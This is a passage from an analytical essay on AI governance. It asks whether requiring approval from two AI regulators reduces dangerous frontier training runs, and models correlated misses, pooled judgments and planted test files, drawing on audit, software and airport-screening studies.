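The protocol grades each auditor against the system under audit, but a two-approval rule would also require using its questions to compare the two auditors with each other. Two regulators could both avoid the developer's technology and each earn a 3 for components while using the same AI reviewer, testing company and list of hazards.

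### The missing measurement

No one has measured ρ for two AI regulators. No pair of them has ever decided on the same training runs.

Measuring how often two regulators make the same error would require many training runs for which the right decision was known. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often a clinician and an AI system are wrong about the same patient before letting one check the other. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the AI in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. That is about twice the 0.7% expected if their errors were independent, even though the correlation between their errors (ρ) is only about 0.1.

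One proposed test is strict: a pair of regulators passes only if the data show convincingly that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the two erred independently. A pair whose errors were independent would pass in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Regulators who see about ten frontier applications a year will never have that many cases.

Any estimate therefore has to come from other reviewers. Correlations were 0.2 to 0.54 for the AI systems reading astrophysics papers and about 0.54 for the Dutch radiologists. If two regulators each missed 10% of dangerous runs, these correlations would put *J* between 2.8% and 5.9%. *J* could easily be higher if the developer left some dangers out of the file both regulators received.

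## When a second approval is worth having, and how to design it

Shared errors and reduced care can cancel the benefit of a second approval together, at levels where neither would do so alone. Suppose a regulator working alone would miss 10% of dangerous runs. Once there are two regulators, each misses a share *m*, which may be higher than 10% because each relies on the other. The second approval makes dangerous runs less likely to start only if

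*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*) < 0.10

The second column of the table gives the miss rate at which the benefit disappears.

| ρ | Each regulator's miss rate must stay below | *J* if each misses 10% | *J* if each misses 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 17.1% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.8 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.5% |

If ρ is 0.5 and each regulator misses 18% of dangerous runs, the share that both miss, *J*, is 0.18² + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.82, or 10.6%. That is slightly worse than the 10% a single regulator missed. With about ten applications a year, nobody would notice that each regulator now catches 82 of every 100 dangerous runs instead of 90.

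At the correlations found in other kinds of review, from 0.2 to about 0.54, the limit on each regulator's miss rate falls from 25% to 16%. A 25% loss of detection, as in the monitoring experiment, would raise a regulator's miss rate from 10% to 32.5% and fail the test at every correlation in the table. People who expected individual feedback avoided that loss, so the same rule could pass or fail depending on how each regulator is held accountable for its work.

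As long as the national regulator stays at 10%, *J* can't exceed 10%, however careless the international body is. A government that adds a second approval should therefore protect the national regulator's staff and standards first.

A weak regulator's miss rate can rise by more percentage points before a second approval stops helping. If the regulator would miss 40% of dangerous runs alone, and ρ is 0.5, requiring both approvals lets fewer dangerous runs through as long as each regulator misses less than 52.5% of them. In every case, the second approval must also stop enough additional dangerous runs to justify the extra safe runs it stops.

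### The same money spent on one regulator

Two regulators cost more than one, so the fairer comparison is with a single regulator that receives both budgets. If ρ is 0.5 and both bodies would keep their miss rates at 10%, the single regulator does better only if the extra money cuts its miss rate below 5.5%. If both miss rates would rise to 15%, the single regulator only has to get below 8.6%.

Whether it can do that depends on how the money is spent. A second team that reads the file in the same way as the first will miss many of the same dangers, whichever regulator employs it. In the earlier example of obvious and subtle dangers, both readers missed the same 8.3% of dangers, and that figure would not change if they worked for one regulator.

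Using a second method can help more, as *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed with data on railway signalling software. Psychologists had planted 16 faults in two simulated programs, using only kinds they had seen at real contractors. They trained some computer science students to check the code by reading it and others to test it by running it. The average checker missed 42.6% of the faults and the average tester missed 48.3%.

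No students worked in pairs, but the share who missed each fault shows how pairs would have done. Two checkers would leave 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. The mixed pair would do best because the two methods tended to miss different faults. Checkers missed 70% of the faults involving the labels for train routes, while testers missed 29%. Testers did worse on the other faults, missing 55% to the checkers' 33%.

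But one regulator could employ both a checker and a tester, so the experiment supports adding a second method without showing that a second regulator is needed.

Software engineers have disagreed about whether the same effort is better spent on one program or several. In 1997 Les Hatton proposed that three ordinary programs voting by majority would be more reliable than one excellent program that took the same effort. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (Pike, 2009), Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001, that one good program is almost always the better use of the effort, even if the three would fail independently.

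Hatton had assumed that voting helps more as the individual programs improve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked this against two sets of data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting groups of three failed 19 times less often than single programs, and 59 times less often once the ten worst programs were removed. In the later experiment with 20 programs, voting helped less when the single programs were more reliable. It cut failures 64-fold in one test condition but only about twofold in another, where single programs were far more reliable. Without a measured correlation between the programs' failures, nobody can say in advance whether it is better to build several programs that vote or one better program.

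Some countries have required companies to hire two auditors, an arrangement closer to having a second regulator. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* models these pairs, assuming each firm can leave work to the other. In the model, two big firms produce evidence no more precise than one big firm would alone, and a big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence. Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005. Danish companies with two auditors had paid higher fees but did not differ significantly on a common measure of audit quality.

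All this favours the single regulator, except when it misses dangerous runs for reasons that more money can't fix. Suppose political pressure would force 5% of dangerous runs through, whatever the staff found. No budget could then bring the national regulator's miss rate below 5%. An international body that the same government couldn't influence, with its usual 10% miss rate, would let through only a tenth of those runs, or 0.5% of all dangerous ones. Protection from political pressure is probably the best reason to pay for a second body instead of a second department.

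### Recording decisions separately

*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a review of safety checks at a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks there had become a habit, with little scrutiny. Staff assumed somebody else would spot any error, and some hesitated to challenge a more senior colleague. Where a check has to be independent, Watson and Sides recommend doing it at a different time and place from the original work, and giving the checker different sources of information.

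The two regulators could each give a signed decision to a third party by a fixed date, and announce nothing until the third party had both. This would lower ρ by preventing either regulator from copying the other, although there is mixed evidence from radiologists on how much blinding helps. It wouldn't necessarily stop either from taking less care, since the control-room partners made less effort even without seeing each other's results. It would also fail if the company or a government leaked the first decision.

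If the two regulators decide separately, the international body must review every application, including those the national regulator will refuse. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, its workload would rise 16%, from 860 files to 1,000. But 1 file in 20 would be dangerous instead of 1 in 172, so its staff would have more reason to look carefully. They would also have no earlier approval to weigh against their own findings.

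### Evidence from outside the file

Regulators benefit from checking applicants' claims themselves, as a test by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, showed. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the test. GAO investigators invented two companies in late 2006 and applied the following February for licences to hold radioactive material, sending one application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a nearly identical one to a state regulator. The commission asked for some corrections by phone and sent a licence after about four weeks. The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office first, and the investigators withdrew their application because there was no office.

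If that company had needed both approvals, the promise of one visit would have been enough to stop it. A second regulator that only read the paperwork might well have approved it too.

A right to inspect helps only if staff use it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the investigators tried again with three fictitious companies that rented empty premises. Officials stopped two applications after site visits. In the third case, an official accepted the company's assurances without examining key parts of the business, and the company got its licence. White (2016), writing on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's blog, explains that the licensing staff in that case had skipped some required steps, whereas the other two offices had completed them all.

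When the file is incomplete, independent inspections can reduce *J* much more than careful reading can. In the earlier example, the file hides the hazard in 5% of dangerous cases, and *J* is 5.3%. If both regulators halved their other misses by reading more carefully, *J* would fall only to 5.1%. If the international body instead discovered half of the hidden hazards through its own inspections, *J* would fall to 2.8%.

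Inspections require staff, legal access and a company willing to let foreigners into its data centre. Governments are still building this capacity at home. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that California's frontier AI law relies on developers to disclose evidence about their own risk management and lets government bodies verify it. They conclude that the state will need to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

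### Dividing the hazards

Two bodies with few experts might divide the work, with the national regulator covering, say, weapons and the international body covering loss of control. Each hazard then gets one check. Suppose the two kinds of danger are equally common, and each body misses 10% of its own kind and doesn't check for the other kind. Each body then misses 55% of all dangerous runs, but *J* is 10%, the same as for one regulator that misses 10% of all dangerous runs.

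Two regulators that divide the hazards between them cover more hazards but add no redundancy. The correlation between their misses is −0.82, which means only that neither checks the other's work, however excellent the figure looks.

A second regulator can be worth more if it covers hazards the first would miss than if it repeats the first one's checks. Suppose the national regulator has no experts on loss of control and would miss every danger of that kind. Adding a body that has such experts cuts the miss rate from 55% to 10%, whereas duplicating the national regulator's work on weapons could never cut it below 50%. Dividing the work also makes each body less tempted to take less care, because it can't rely on the other to check its own hazards.

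Each regulator may leave a hazard to the other, so that neither checks it. The Danish law on joint audits had no specific rule on how the two auditors should share the work, according to a study cited by H2A, the French audit regulator. Governments could avoid this problem by publishing a list of hazards that names the body responsible for each and marks the few that both must check. Those few should be the hazards that would do the most harm or that a single reviewer most often misses. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, and neither body would be assigned a new kind of danger until it was added.

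### What the two bodies can share

Full separation weakens each regulator's review when few people can judge a frontier training run. Suppose dividing the available specialists leaves each regulator missing 18% of dangerous runs, with ρ at 0.5. As calculated above, *J* is 10.6%. If both regulators consult one shared pool instead, each might miss only 10%, while ρ rises to 0.8 because they hear the same advice. *J* is then 8.2%, so sharing is better.

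If dividing the specialists would raise each miss rate only from 10% to 12%, separate teams do better, with a *J* of 6.7%. The choice depends mainly on how much worse a smaller team would perform. A reasonable compromise is for the regulators to share whatever is expensive to build and easy to check, such as testing software and secure computers, but to have separate people interpret the results.

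To limit leaks, a company could keep its most sensitive records in one secure building and let both regulators' staff read them there at different times. This would let the international body see as much as the national regulator does, which would lower the international body's miss rate. But both regulators would still depend on the company to put everything relevant in the building.

The regulators can also pool their judgments once each has recorded its own. Pooling matters most when both have approved a run with doubts, since one refusal already stops it. In the earlier calculation with danger scores, averaging the two scores cut the share of dangerous runs missed from 12.7% to 6.1% without increasing the share of safe runs refused. To do this, the regulators would have to agree beforehand what average is too high, and each would have to record its level of concern along with its yes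 or no.

### Published reasons and responsibility for errors

To make each regulator accountable for its own decision, governments could set up an independent inquiry whenever only one approves a run. The inquiry would determine which regulator was right and publish its finding. This should lower both miss rates, but it takes time and may reveal secrets. It could also lead a nervous regulator to refuse more safe runs, because a wrong refusal is harder to expose than a wrong approval.

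A subtler drawback of publishing reasons is that a regulator may neglect work that is harder to see. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an agency whose overseer can only accept or veto its work. The overseer sees some of the agency's effort, such as compiling a detailed record and answering objections, but can't easily see other effort, such as making the scientific analysis sound. Oversight can improve the agency's work, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer sees and too little into the rest.

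An AI regulator in this position might write a careful 200-page report but skip a difficult test that would probably have found nothing. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson expect that giving overseers expertise or making disclosure easier would help more than compelling disclosure. They also point out that different overseers may see different kinds of effort, though each added layer costs money and still leaves gaps.

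### Planting files with known faults

Airports test their security screeners by adding X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. European rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many fake threats. The tests also mean that screeners see threats more often, which should help them notice real ones.

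Two AI regulators could receive planted applications in the same way. An office outside both would write an application with a known danger, send it to both, and stop the process before an approval took legal effect. Because the office would know the right answer, it could measure both miss rates, *J* and ρ, which an inquiry into disagreements could not do. It could also hold each regulator responsible for a miss even if the other caught the danger.

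Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images of fake threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who caught more of the fake threats also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through. But each screener had to see about 100 images before the results could separate good screeners from poor ones reliably enough by the usual standard, and closer to 200 where the result had consequences for the individual.

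### How many planted files a test needs

If *J* were 2%, the chance of getting through 150 planted files without a joint miss would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. A clean record on 150 files would therefore put *J* below about 2% with 95% confidence. It would take only 29 clean files to put *J* below 10% with the same confidence, but almost 300 to put it below 1%.

Even a good pair of regulators, with a true *J* of 1%, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 150 files without a joint miss. If each regulator missed 15 of the files and 8 of these were the same, the best estimate of *J* would be 5.3%, with ρ at about 0.48, but the 95% range for *J* would run from about 2% to 10%. The second regulator would stop most of the dangerous runs that the first approves if *J* were 2%, but almost none if it were 10%.

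There are few real applications to hide the planted ones among. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast a median of 14 to 16 released models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found a historical median of only 3 notable models a year that close to the largest run, and projected 11 for 2030. These figures count models, not applications, but they fit the earlier estimate of about ten runs a year.

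At 15 real applications a year, 150 planted files would equal ten years of real applications. If they were all planted in one year, 10 of every 11 files would be fake, and reviewers would soon treat each new file as an exercise. If the regulators instead matched the airport, which put fake threats in 2.9% of bags, they would see a planted file about once every two years.

A fixed compute threshold would bring in more applications as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected a total of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. More applications would make planted files easier to hide, but each regulator would have less time for each one it reviews.

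Planting several faults in each file, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with scientific papers, would require fewer files. Fifteen files with ten faults each would give 150 chances to miss a fault. But a reviewer who is rushed or careless with one file may miss several of its faults, so the 150 chances wouldn't be independent. If the correlation within a file were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 79 independent tests, and a clean record would only put *J* below about 4%. The regulators would also have to report every fault they found, whereas in a real review they could stop at the first serious one, since that is enough to refuse the run.

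### Whether anyone could plant a realistic file

GAO could invent companies because the United States had about 22,000 licences for radioactive material, and one more small applicant attracted no attention. Only five to ten companies can attempt a frontier training run, and the regulators would know them all. A planted file would have to come from one of those companies, with its consent, and the company's staff would have to keep up the pretence if a regulator called with questions.

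An inspector who checked a planted file against the actual data centre or network would also discover that it was fake. Planted files can therefore show how well the regulators read, but not how well they investigate, which is where a second body could add most. To test investigation, a developer could leave a harmless gap in the restrictions on a test network and see whether either regulator's team found it.

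Even airports struggle to make their fake threat images convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third looked wrong. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was lying where no attacker would put it. The share that looked wrong was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Staff who see such images may learn to spot signs of fakery rather than threats.

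Reviewers' familiarity with the test material is another problem. Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose and the differences between them shrank, so telling good screeners from poor ones took about twice as many images at the end as at the start. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A regulator's few reviewers would remember a file they had spent weeks on, so each planted file could be used only once.

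Regulators' scores on planted files would probably also overstate how well they catch real dangers, because the files can include only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Screeners at the airport caught 79% of the real items in covert tests and a higher share of the fake threats. The airport could measure this difference because it had real prohibited items to send through, but nobody could responsibly submit a dangerous training run to test whether two regulators would stop it.
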